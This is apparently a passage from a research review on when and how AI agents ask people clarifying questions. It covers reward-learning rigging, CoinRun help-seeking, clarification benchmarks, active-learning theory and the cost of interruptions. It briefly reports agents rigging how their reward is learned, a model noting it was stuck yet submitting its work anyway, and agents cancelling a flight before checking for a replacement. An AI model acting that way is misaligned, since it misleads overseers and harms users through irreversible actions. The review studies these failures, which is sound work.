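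The most direct response to rigging is to fix the rule for asking in advance. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by choosing a default policy and defining the reward as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. For example, they could tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a note, but that note isn't evidence of what the envelope would have contained. In the grid, the default was to visit the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", an agent with this rule went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

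This prevents the agent from choosing the answer, but only because the designers have chosen the procedure. If the parents disagree, making the father the default would give the child the other career. Choosing the question order in the 1950 survey by lot would have the same weakness. If half the public had heard each order, about 55% would have approved of communist journalists, and that figure would depend on the procedure as much as on anyone's opinion.

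The designers also have to get the rule right early, with definitions of "asking" and "parent" that still apply in situations they haven't foreseen. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues expect that the process will almost certainly become riggable if people are allowed to modify it while it runs to correct mistakes.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions (2024)* examines eight ways to define alignment for people whose preferences change, and suggests that there may be no definitive standard of what is best for them. If so, choosing a rule for asking people is partly a value judgement. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* illustrates this with the question of whether people's behaviour when drunk reveals their true values. Whoever decides whether those values count will probably be sober, and so will be judging from one of the two states being compared.

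## Whether the agent notices that it should ask

An agent must notice an ambiguity before it can ask about it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent call on an expert for help and recorded when it did.

### A CoinRun agent with an expert on call

The researchers trained a novice on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. The novice then played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. At any step it could ask the expert to choose its next move. Asking didn't lower the score, so the researchers compared rules that made the novice ask equally often.

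Five of the rules used the novice's action probabilities. Under one, for example, the novice asked when the highest probability was unusually low, and under another, when the entropy was unusually high. Values recorded in training determined what counted as unusual. All five rules did better than no help, even when the novice asked very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others.

But the novice mostly asked after reaching the far wall, where the coin used to be, and rarely when it passed the coin. In a video game it can sometimes turn back, but a robot that asks about the laptop only after spilling coffee on it can no longer prevent the spill.

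The researchers next tried rules that look for unusual observations. They trained a detector to map the observations from training into as small a sphere as possible, and the novice asked for help when a new observation landed far from the centre. A detector that used the game's images barely improved on the action-based rules, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. One that used the novice's internal features (the activity in the second-to-last layer of its network) worked better, but the requests it triggered had no apparent connection with the coin.

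Asking at random, with a fixed probability at every step, did significantly better than the action-based rules and about as well as the observation-based ones. The researchers suspect that random requests help because many of them come early, before the novice has made a mistake. This result may overstate how well random asking works, because every test level had a coin that the novice could miss. If only one level in fifty had a misplaced coin, most random requests would come in levels where the novice needed no help with its goal.

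### Why the requests came too late

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two comparison policies on the test levels. At each step, these policies chose between the novice's move and the expert's. A real agent wouldn't have this training, but the policies show what information a good rule could use.

| What the policy reads | How often it asks with the coin present | How often it asks with the coin absent |
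|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The novice's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than every other rule, and also better than the expert playing alone. The policy that took images as input consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level. The one that used internal features asked near ledges, regardless of where the coin was. Many coins lay on ledges, so the expert's help with jumping often led the agent to the coin.

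Trinh and colleagues conclude that the novice's internal features don't represent the coin. In training, the coin was always by the wall, so the novice could earn its reward without tracking the coin separately from the wall. If they are right, no rule that uses only those features or the action probabilities can respond to a misplaced coin. Their conclusion agrees with Langosco and colleagues' finding that a coin made no discernible difference to their critic's predictions.

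The diagnosis may not apply to every agent, or even to every layer of this one. *Understanding RL Vision* describes a CoinRun network whose features detect various objects in the game, and an earlier layer of the novice might likewise have detected the coin. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network (2023)*, a network learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network often still went to the corner, but in some mazes it went to the cheese. Missing features also can't explain why the detector that read raw images did so poorly. The coin was in those images, but the detector had no way to tell which unusual details mattered.

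A follow-up, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), compared 23 methods in 19 environments and penalized each request. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. Among policies trained on the test conditions, those given raw observations did better in 15 of the 19 environments than those given only the novice's features or action probabilities. The test conditions included larger mazes and harder levels, so these results are more about noticing a lack of skill than about noticing a wrong goal.

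### Confident about the wrong goal

Action probabilities measure how undecided an agent is about what to do, not how uncertain it is about what the person wants. Suppose a CoinRun agent that has learned "go right" comes to a fork with two equally good routes to the wall. It gives each route a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is 1 bit, but learning more about the goal wouldn't help it choose. When it later passes the coin, it may give "keep going right" a probability of 0.99, so the entropy is only 0.08 bits, even though this is where it most needs to ask.

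An agent that kept several candidate rewards in mind would choose action a with probability

P(a) = Σ_R P(R) P(a | R).

If the CoinRun agent gave "get the coin" and "go right" equal weight, its action probabilities would split when it reached the coin. Instead, it effectively gives "go right" a probability of 1, so the sum over goals reduces to P(a | "go right"), and any remaining uncertainty is about how to go right.

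*Clarify, Abstain or Answer? (2026)* makes a similar distinction for language models. A model's answers to the same question can vary because the question has several meanings, in which case the model should ask the user. They can also vary because the model is unsure of the facts, in which case it should decline to answer.

Language models can often detect ambiguity when told to look for it. But *Knowing but Not Showing (2026)* found that models that recognised a question as ambiguous rarely mentioned the ambiguity when asked to answer the question.

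*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they should ask, using 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, and a simulated colleague who could fill them. Models solved 75–89% of the tasks when given all the information, but 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The GPT models rarely detected the gaps and carried on with false assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 detected more, but in 45% of one class of failures it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

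Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.33 and Muse Wonder scored 79.67. Training can also improve this skill directly. *HiL-Bench* trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions that addressed a real gap and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks.

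These scores probably overstate how often an agent would notice a rival extension of its reward. The instructions in HiL-Bench mention that a knowledgeable colleague is available, and the tasks are nearly impossible without asking. In *PersonaCUABench (2026)*, agents operated computers for simulated users who left some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked across the whole benchmark, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already stated.

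Language models can also notice too late that they should ask. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe agents that cancel a customer's flight and only then discover there is no suitable replacement. They tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and stop or ask in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

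### Finding what a person neglected to show

An agent can also look for signs of ambiguity in the human data. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues use the variation between a person's demonstrations. Someone who cares about keeping a cup upright, and pays attention to it, will hold it at nearly the same angle every time. If another feature varies widely, such as the distance to a laptop, the person may have neglected it.

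The robot calculates the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. A variance is hard to judge alone, because some features naturally vary more than others. The researchers therefore simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and demonstrators who ignore it, and record how much the feature varies in each case. For a set of features U that the person may have neglected,

P(U | variances) ∝ P(U) Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ),

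where σᵢ² is the variance of feature i, and oᵢ is 0 if the feature is in U and 1 otherwise. The robot asks about the most probable set. Suppose it starts with a 20% probability that the person neglected the laptop, and the observed variance is eight times as likely under neglect as under attention. The odds rise from 1 to 4 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

If the robot relied on high variance alone, it would also ask about the fork and the fruit bowl. So a language model first removes features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it.

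In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and received up to five more. It generally recovered the reward better when it asked about the features it had detected as neglected than when it asked about random ones, and it came close to matching a robot that was told which features were neglected. The gain was smaller for some pairs of features. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because demonstrations that were good on the other three features tended to be good on height too.

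In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could detect that feature itself. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards, naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021. Demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and demonstrations given after people watched the robot's own attempt made it worse by 0.016. Much of this difference arose because the learning algorithm gave the named feature more weight when it interpreted the new demonstrations. When the researchers used the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The weighting is only justified if the robot has identified the right feature, so detection still matters. People often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn after watching its attempt, so they couldn't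 easily detect it for the robot.

The variance test is less suited to features that always occur together. If a person demonstrates CoinRun only on levels with the coin at the wall, every demonstration ends at both. The final distances to the coin and to the wall would both have almost no variance, so the test would count both as well taught. Like the agent, the test could miss the ambiguity because the demonstrations never separate the coin from the wall.

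### Checking whether the answer changes the program

In *ConTra* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model searches for ambiguities in a request for a program, then discards those that make no difference. The model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers, until two rounds in a row add nothing new. It removes questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers.

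For each remaining question, the model writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other. It runs all six on the same set of at least seven inputs. An output counts as stable if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it. ConTra keeps the question only if the two groups have different stable outputs on at least one input. Requiring two programs to agree makes it less likely that a bug in one program will be mistaken for an ambiguity. An older method, ClarifyGPT, compares programs written from the unclarified request. Some of these programs differ only because of errors, so ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions.

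The researchers tested ConTra with four language models on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, allowing at most five questions per request. On average, 45.4% of its questions matched one the benchmark listed as necessary, and it asked 38.0% of the necessary questions. The harmonic mean of these two measures, calculated for each model and then averaged, was 41.2%, compared with 27.3% for the best rival.

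The initial search found most of the necessary questions, but only about half were left after the filters, and the agents then asked 38.0%. In a test with GPT-5-mini, comparing the programs' behaviour raised the share of useful questions from 28.0% to 36.2%, but lowered the share of necessary questions asked from 38.9% to 34.6%. The researchers acknowledge that two answers can still lead to different behaviour on inputs that nobody tried. A similar check that used only CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall would discard the question about the coin.

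ConTra had a small effect on the finished programs. Its share of correct programs was 1.2 percentage points higher than the best rival's with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.6 points higher with GPT-5.5. ConTra may be more useful for exposing choices that an agent has already made. In a test on 40 programming tasks, Fang and colleagues had a second instance of the agent's model review the finished code without seeing the agent's report. This review was the only source for 116 of the 262 decisions that the tool listed.

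### Consequences for the four positions

An ensemble can detect an ambiguity only if its members have access to the feature that separates the candidates. If Trinh and colleagues' diagnosis is right, reward networks built on the novice's internal features would agree at the coin, no matter how many there were. Networks that process the images separately could disagree there, but this isn't guaranteed. The success of random asking is also a reason to make some queries outside the region where the networks disagree.

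The best evidence that an agent can notice the coin comes from building diverse candidate rewards. The ACE agent of Armstrong and colleagues worked from raw images and produced "get the coin" as a candidate, while the anomaly detector that read raw images helped very little. A likely reason is that the detector responds to anything unusual, whereas a search for rival rewards looks for other explanations of the rewards in training. But ACE had to explore the new levels first, so it could have missed several coins before it had a question to ask.

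Calculating the value of an answer doesn't help an agent notice an ambiguity that its list of candidates leaves out. ConTra suggests a workable approach: the agent first searches widely for questions, then checks whether the answers matter. ConTra's check is cruder than calculating the expected value of information, because it counts a difference on one obscure input as much as a difference that ruins the program.

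The evidence has less bearing on Armstrong's argument that asking people eventually stops yielding answers, because HiL-Bench accepts only gaps with a single correct answer and ConTra's benchmark supplies an answer to every necessary question. Agents still miss many such questions, so failing to notice them is probably a more common problem at present than a lack of answers. But an agent that became good at these tests might still not recognise a question on which people have no settled view.

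## How many answers are needed

An agent that has noticed an ambiguity may need one answer or thousands to resolve it. The label complexity of a query method is the number of answers it needs to settle, with probability at least 1 − δ, on a candidate that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. The designer chooses ε and δ. Greater confidence usually requires few extra answers, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so most of the theory is about ε.

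Theorists compare query methods with passive learning, in which the person answers questions about randomly drawn cases. To place a cut-off such as the coffee robot's with an error rate of at most ε, a passive learner needs about 1/ε answers, while binary search needs about log₂(1/ε). For an error rate of one in a thousand, that is roughly 1,000 answers against 10. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, ask which families of candidates allow a saving this large. Many don't, because of how their members disagree with one another.

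### The disagreement coefficient

Suppose an agent has ruled out every candidate that is wrong on more than 1% of cases. The survivors are all nearly right, but they may be wrong in different places, so together they can disagree about far more than 1% of cases. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how far the disagreement spreads. For a given error rate r, take every candidate that differs from the right one on at most a fraction r of cases. Find the share of cases on which at least two of these candidates disagree, and divide it by r. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio for any r from ε upwards:

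θ = max over r ≥ ε of P(DIS(B(r))) / r,

where B(r) is the set of candidates within r of the right one, and DIS(B(r)) is the set of cases they disagree about.

For the coffee robot's 1,000 paths, the candidates that are wrong on at most 10 paths (r = 1%) have cut-offs within 10 places of the right one. They disagree about 20 paths, or 2% of the total, and 2% divided by 1% is 2. Other values of r give the same ratio unless the cut-off is near one end, so θ is 2.

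*Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a version of the Cohn, Atlas and Ladner procedure that halves the error in each phase. The number of answers it needs also depends on the VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible a family of candidates is. This dimension is the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible combination. For cut-offs, d is 1, because no cut-off makes a close path acceptable and a more distant one unacceptable.

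If the surviving candidates are wrong on at most a fraction r of cases, a passive learner needs about d/r answers to halve that error. The agent can infer most of those answers itself, because the survivors disagree on at most a fraction θr of cases. It has to ask only about d/r × θr = dθ of them, however small r has become. Reaching an error of ε takes about log(1/ε) halvings. So when some candidate is exactly right and every answer is correct, the total is roughly

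dθ ln(1/ε), compared with d/ε for passive learning.

These expressions leave out constant factors and some logarithms. For the robot's paths with ε = 0.001, the active bound is 2 × 6.9, or about 14. The procedure also needed about 14 questions on average when the paths came in random order, though bounds of this kind are rarely so close to the actual number.

The coefficient can be as large as 1/ε, and then the saving disappears. Even for familiar kinds of model, a small coefficient can depend on special conditions. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for decision trees, which classify a case by a series of tests on its features. The paper's method needs very few answers if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data has a regular, grid-like structure. Without these conditions, the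 number of answers can grow much faster, as a power of the problem's size instead of a power of its logarithm.

### Rare exceptions and the star number

Suppose instead that the coffee robot may meet 1,000 situations, and the owner is happy with its usual behaviour in all of them except perhaps one. There are 1,001 candidates, just as there were for the paths, because there is one with no exception and one for each situation that could be the exception. Ten answers were enough to find the right cut-off, but here each reply of "that's fine" eliminates only one candidate, so confirming that there is no exception takes all 1,000 answers. If there is an exception, the robot finds it after about 500 questions on average, whatever order it asks them in.

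Each candidate with an exception differs from the baseline on only one case in 1,000, but for every case, at least one candidate differs from the baseline. The disagreement coefficient is therefore 1 divided by 0.001, or 1,000.

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) captures this pattern in a quantity called the star number. It is the largest number of cases for which some baseline candidate has, for each case, a rival that differs from it on that case and none of the others. The star number is 1,000 for the single exception. It is 2 for cut-offs, because only the last unacceptable path and the first acceptable one can be reclassified without reclassifying others.

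When the family of candidates is infinite, the answers are correct and there is a supply of real cases, the star number determines whether large savings are possible. The number of answers needed in the worst case grows with log(1/ε) if the star number is finite, and at least in proportion to 1/ε if it is infinite. The second rate is no better than that of passive learning, apart from constants and logarithms. Hanneke and Yang also showed that almost every earlier measure of difficulty, including the disagreement coefficient, equals the star number in the worst case. According to Wang and Dughmi, relatively few families have a finite star number.

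If a learned reward consists of a general rule plus rare, unrelated exceptions, no choice of questions will find the exceptions with only a few answers. But whether exceptions are unrelated depends on which candidate rewards the agent considers. An agent that treated every CoinRun level with a misplaced coin as a separate possible exception would have to ask about each one, but if "get the coin" is among its candidates, one reliable answer settles them all.

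Broader questions could also reduce the number of answers needed. If the robot could ask "Is there anything you'd object to in these 500 situations?", it could halve the possibilities each time and finish in about ten answers. Wang and Dughmi mention questions about whole regions among several richer kinds of query. But the owner would have to think through 500 situations to answer, and could easily overlook the one that matters.

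The worst case is also less discouraging if the exception isn't vanishingly rare. In *Activized Learning*, Hanneke proves that with error-free answers, any passive method can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer answers, for every nontrivial target and every distribution of cases. For example, suppose the exception covers an unbroken 1% of a range. Random questions find it after about 100 attempts on average, and binary search then locates its edges. Demanding more accuracy doesn't lengthen the random search, whereas in the star-number result it can, because the exception can shrink along with ε.

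### When no candidate is exactly right

Often even the best candidate is wrong on some fraction ν of cases, either because the person's answers vary or because no candidate quite captures what they want. The target ε is then the amount by which the agent's error rate may exceed the best candidate's. A single contradiction is no longer enough to rule out a candidate, because some answers contradict the best one too.

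With the same omissions as before, Zhang and Zhou give d(ν + ε)/ε² as the standard bound for passive learning and

dθ (ln(1/ε) + ν²/ε²)

for methods that ask in the disagreement region. No general method can avoid the last term. In the worst case, every method needs a number of answers at least proportional to dν²/ε², by an argument that, as Hanneke and Yang explain, originated with Kääriäinen in 2006. If the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time and the agent may do at most one percentage point worse, then (0.1/0.01)² is 100. The logarithm in the bound is only 4.6. Halving ε would raise the 100 to 400.

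The square arises because two nearly equal rates are hard to tell apart. Suppose two candidates both agree with the person on 80% of cases and contradict each other on the remaining 20%. In those remaining cases, the person sides with candidate A 52.5% of the time and candidate B 47.5%. A is therefore wrong on 9.5% of all cases and B on 10.5%, a gap of one percentage point. To pick the better candidate with 95% confidence, an agent needs about 1,080 answers on cases where the two disagree. The constant factors that the bounds leave out can evidently be large.

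A passive learner would need more answers, about 5,400, because the candidates would agree on four in five of its questions. Whether choosing questions always saves some answers in this way remained open for about two decades. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, gave a method that never needs more answers than the usual passive bound and needs exponentially fewer for some families. But *Active Learning via Regression Beyond Realizability* (2025) sums up earlier work as showing that active learning can't, in general, significantly outperform passive learning when nothing is known about how the answers arise.

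*Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) proves that active learning always reduces the leading term, the part of the count that dominates when ε is small compared with ν. The best active method's leading term is the passive one multiplied by a factor proportional to ν. With d = 1, ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the passive term is 0.1/0.01² = 1,000 and the active term is 100. Earlier general bounds multiplied the 100 by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, so they guaranteed no saving once the coefficient reached 10. Hanneke's method removes that multiplier from the leading term for every family of candidates.

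"Always better" can mean only slightly better. If the best candidate is wrong on 40% of cases, a factor of 0.4 is a modest saving that constants could outweigh in practice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that rare exceptions can be learned from few answers. When some candidate is exactly right, ν is zero and the leading term vanishes, so the limits set by the star number apply again.

Some questions go to cases where the answer hardly matters. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) points out that any method that keeps asking until it is certain can have difficulty when the person is equally likely to give either answer, even though both verdicts are then equally good. Hanneke and Yang's method repeats questions to average out errors, but limits how many it asks about such near-ties.

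Fewer answers may also be enough when the person always answers a given question the same way but no candidate matches all the answers. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) studies this setting for passive learning. It leaves active learning to future work, but suggests, based on the case of two candidates, that the advantage there could be significant.

### Picking one of a few heads

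If an agent has only a short list of candidates, it can measure each one's error directly. Lee and colleagues give a bound for DivDis, in which a person's labels decide between the heads of a network. With N heads, and a gap of Δ between the error rates of the best two, the number of random labels that suffices to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ is

m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ².

On m random cases, the chance that a head's measured error rate is off by Δ/2 or more is at most 2 exp(−mΔ²/2). If no head's measurement is off by that much, the best head also scores best. Adding up the chances for all N heads and setting the total equal to δ gives the formula. For 95% confidence, it gives these numbers:

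| Heads | Gap between the best two | Labels that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 36 |
| 64 | 50 points | 63 |
| 2 | 10 points | 877 |
| 64 | 10 points | 1,570 |

Training 32 times as many heads less than doubles the number of answers needed, but a gap one fifth as wide multiplies that number by 25. A designer who is unsure how many heads to train therefore has little reason to train fewer just to reduce the number of labels.

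The formula assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample, but DivDis normally requests labels for the cases its heads disagree on most, which can require far fewer answers. For example, if two heads differ by 10 points in accuracy and disagree on exactly 10% of cases, the better head must be right every time they disagree. One correct answer from that 10% is then enough to identify the better head, whereas the formula gives 877.

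DivDis asks about the inputs where its heads disagree most, and no guarantee covers this way of choosing questions. A head could be more accurate than its rivals on those inputs but less accurate on milder disagreements, which may be more common. With two heads, drawing questions at random from all the inputs where they disagree avoids this problem.

### Invented cases and real ones

An agent that can invent cases, as ReQueST does, sometimes needs far fewer answers than one that has to choose from a pool of real ones. In Wang and Dughmi's main example, each candidate divides a flat surface with a straight line, with acceptable cases on one side and unacceptable ones on the other. Suppose the pool is 1,000 points around a circle, and the person accepts just one. Because a straight line can separate any single point from the rest, an agent that asks only about these points has the same problem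 as the coffee robot with one exception, and may need almost 1,000 answers.

Questions about places well outside the circle are more informative. The line that cuts off the accepted point has half of the surface beyond it. Far from the circle, that half covers nearly half of all directions, so the answer about one distant place eliminates about half of the possibilities. About ten such questions are enough to find the point. In general, asking about invented cases reduces the worst-case number of questions for this family from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε).

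Being able to invent cases doesn't help with every family of candidates. If the acceptable cases form one short stretch of a line, answers about the rest of the line don't help locate it, so the agent has to search even if it can ask about any case. Inventing cases therefore lets the agent find a rare exception with few questions only when the exception follows from a broader rule that also affects other cases. Nobody has fully worked out which families benefit. Wang and Dughmi conjecture that this depends on how evenly invented questions can split the remaining candidates.

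A rich enough pool can serve almost as well. Sharma shows that for flat boundaries through a fixed point in n dimensions, a pool that meets the two conditions on coverage and concentration needs a number of answers proportional to at most

n log³ n × log(n/(εδ)).

Even in a simple case with evenly spread data, every method needs at least about n log(1/ε) answers, so using the pool adds few. If either condition fails, the number can rise to about 1/ε, compared with about log(1/ε) for a learner that makes up its own cases.

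An agent that relies on a pool may have to examine many real cases before it finds the right ones to ask about. Sharma proves that in three or more dimensions, no limit on this number set in advance is enough. For any such limit, some distribution of cases meets both conditions and still forces the agent to ask roughly 1/ε questions. The number of cases that Sharma's method examines grows exponentially with n, even when the data is evenly spread. A learned reward can depend on thousands of features, so inventing cases may be the only practical way to get the low question count. However, Wang and Dughmi note that researchers have often considered invented queries impractical because they can look unnatural or be hard to interpret.

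### Learning a reward for an agent

Kong and Yang prove a bound for reinforcement learning itself. They assume that the chance of a person calling a given action good is always at least γ away from one half. If each attempt at the task lasts H steps, and D measures the complexity of the family of possible answer functions, the number of questions is roughly proportional to

H × D² / γ².

When the answers depend on a weighted sum of features, D is roughly the number of features. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a γ of 0.3, so 1/γ² is about 11. If they are right only 55% of the time, γ is 0.05 and 1/γ² is 400.

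Unlike the bounds for classifiers, this bound doesn't contain ε, so demanding better behaviour doesn't raise the number of questions. This is because the reward has only two values. The agent chooses enough cases that any two functions which roughly agree on them differ by at most γ on the rest of its data. With high probability, it then has the correct verdict on every case it collected.

To behave better, the agent needs more exploration rather than more answers, since the number of practice attempts grows with 1/ε². It chooses all its questions before it receives any answers, so a person can answer them in one sitting.

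In a small simulation, the agent needed about 70 answers to come within 0.02 of the best possible score, while an agent that asked at random needed about 200. This reduction is useful but far from exponential. The guarantee also assumes there are no near-ties. If even one action in the environment leaves the person almost undecided, γ is close to zero and the bound becomes enormous.

### Average error and harm in use

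In the classifier bounds, ε is the average error rate over the supply of cases that the agent learned from. If an agent pursuing the learned reward reaches some situations C times as often as they appeared in that supply, its error rate in use can be as high as Cε.

Suppose one delivery in a thousand went past an open laptop, but the coffee robot now always takes that route. Then C is 1,000, and keeping the error in use below 1% requires an ε of 0.00001. How many more answers this takes depends on the candidates. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the bound from about 14 answers to 23 for cut-offs, and the count from about 1,000 to 100,000 for unrelated exceptions.

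Kong and Yang's proof requires the learned reward to be right wherever the agent might go, not only where it has been. To meet this requirement, they first have the agent explore without any reward until its data represents whatever any policy could reach. A program can do this in a small simulated world, but a robot can't visit every kitchen before it asks its first question. Exploration also can't reveal situations that don't exist yet, such as a heart transplant before surgeons had performed one.

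An average also doesn't show which cases the errors fall on. When Lee and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on fully confounded Waterbirds, it got 60.5% of test pictures right overall but only 7.0% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. An error rate doesn't reflect how serious each error is either, since a misplaced cup handle counts as much as a spill on the laptop.

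One way to protect rare situations is to require a low error rate in each of k kinds of situation separately. With 50 equally common kinds, a candidate that is wrong on 1% of all cases could be wrong on half of one kind. Zhang and Zhou study how many answers the stricter requirement takes. If some candidate is exactly right, the number is roughly θ(d + k) ln(1/ε), where θ is now the largest disagreement coefficient among the k kinds. For the robot's cut-off, with ε at 0.01, replacing one guarantee on the average error rate with 50 separate guarantees raises the number of answers from about 9 to about 470.

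If no candidate is exactly right, a method that has to choose one of the listed candidates needs many more answers, a number at least proportional to kν/ε². With ν at 0.1, that is 50,000, ignoring constant factors. The designer also has to name the 50 kinds in advance and supply examples of each.

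## What questions cost the people who answer

Label complexity counts every answer as one, whether the person glanced at two clips or thought for ten minutes. The 900 answers that taught a simulated robot to do backflips took under an hour, or about four seconds each. At that pace, the coffee robot's owner could give about 450 answers in half an hour. A person would need much longer to choose between two reward functions that differ in 20 features.

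Asking only when the expected value of information exceeds the penalty for asking has the same weakness if every question carries the same penalty, as in Dong and colleagues' work. In practice, the burden on the person also depends on what they were doing when the question arrived and how many questions they had already answered, perhaps from several agents.

### Putting a price on a question

Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, propose a measure called user-attention cost. For all the questions q that an agent asks during a task, it is

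A = Σ_q [1 + e(q) + w(q)].

The effort score e(q) runs from 0 for a message that is easy to read and act on to 1 for one that is very hard. The avoidability score w(q) runs from 0 for a question worth asking to 1 for a pointless one. Each question's cost is therefore between 1 and 3. A language model assigns both scores. It rates a question as worth asking only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it and the user can supply it. A question about a shopper's size can meet these conditions, but one about a price shown on the product page fails because the agent can look it up.

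Two annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choice almost as well (73.6%), while the number of words in the questions did little better than chance (56.7%). Avoidable questions seem to tire people more than long ones. But the annotators were reading conversations with simulated users, so the comparison doesn't measure how tiring it is to stop work and answer.

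### Cutting the number of questions

The same researchers tested interruption budgets, which cap the number of questions an agent may ask before it has to continue a task without asking. Eight language models worked on 382 customer-service tasks for simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a cap, the models averaged 2.84 questions per task and 49.4 points out of 100.

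| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The capped agents kept 86–94% of the total score, but that overstates how much of the benefit of asking they kept. Agents that asked nothing already earned about 35 points, so asking added only about 14, and a cap of one question lost half of that gain.

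Without a cap of three questions, agents asked extra questions that earned only 1.8 points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. The cap is therefore better for users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

Milder methods had little effect. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on people who answer by 16%, and a rule that compared each question's estimated information gain with a threshold didn't reduce it at all. The second result is only weak evidence about rules based on the expected value of information.

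Some models also gain far more per question. On telephone and internet support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A cap on questions that suits a model with low gains per question can therefore be too strict for one with higher gains.

Zhang and colleagues also had each model check its proposed questions against a record of what the user had already said. This reduced attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. The check removed 20% of the questions with low value scores and only 5% of those with high scores. But in an online shopping task, it sometimes blocked useful questions because it treated options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. The agents in that task were already asking too little, and discovered only 31.1% of the shopper's hidden requirements even without a cap.

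### When the answer arrives

An answer can also come too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the agent had used a set fraction of the actions it would normally need. The missing piece could be the goal (such as what kind of report to produce), an input (such as which data to use), a constraint, or background knowledge.

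The table gives the share of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts:

| Task and missing information | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, goal | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 40% |
| Using software tools, input | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 25% | 33% |
| Repairing code, goal | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 71% | 46% |
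| Repairing code, input | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On the tool tasks, an early answer about the goal was almost as good as a complete request, but most of its value had gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues explain this by the work the agent has already committed to. If C(t) is the share of its actions up to time t that depended on the missing information, they propose that

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t)).

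An agent that uses 30 actions on a table of calendar quarters can't recover those actions when it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. A missing input should affect fewer actions, and the agent can sometimes work it out by exploring.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs stay useful until about halfway through a task. This overstates the benefit on the tool tasks, where an answer at 30% or 50% raised success by only 3 percentage points over no answer. They also say that asking after the midpoint is worse than never asking, but the code repair results contradict this: even at 90%, supplying any of the four kinds of information worked better than withholding it. On simulated office work, the timing of answers about goals made no clear difference, though agents rarely succeeded there even with complete instructions. Each row of the table is based on only 18 to 28 combinations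 of task and model, so the broad advantage of early answers is more reliable than any exact deadline.

When the models were free to ask questions on the office tasks, they often waited. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through the session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

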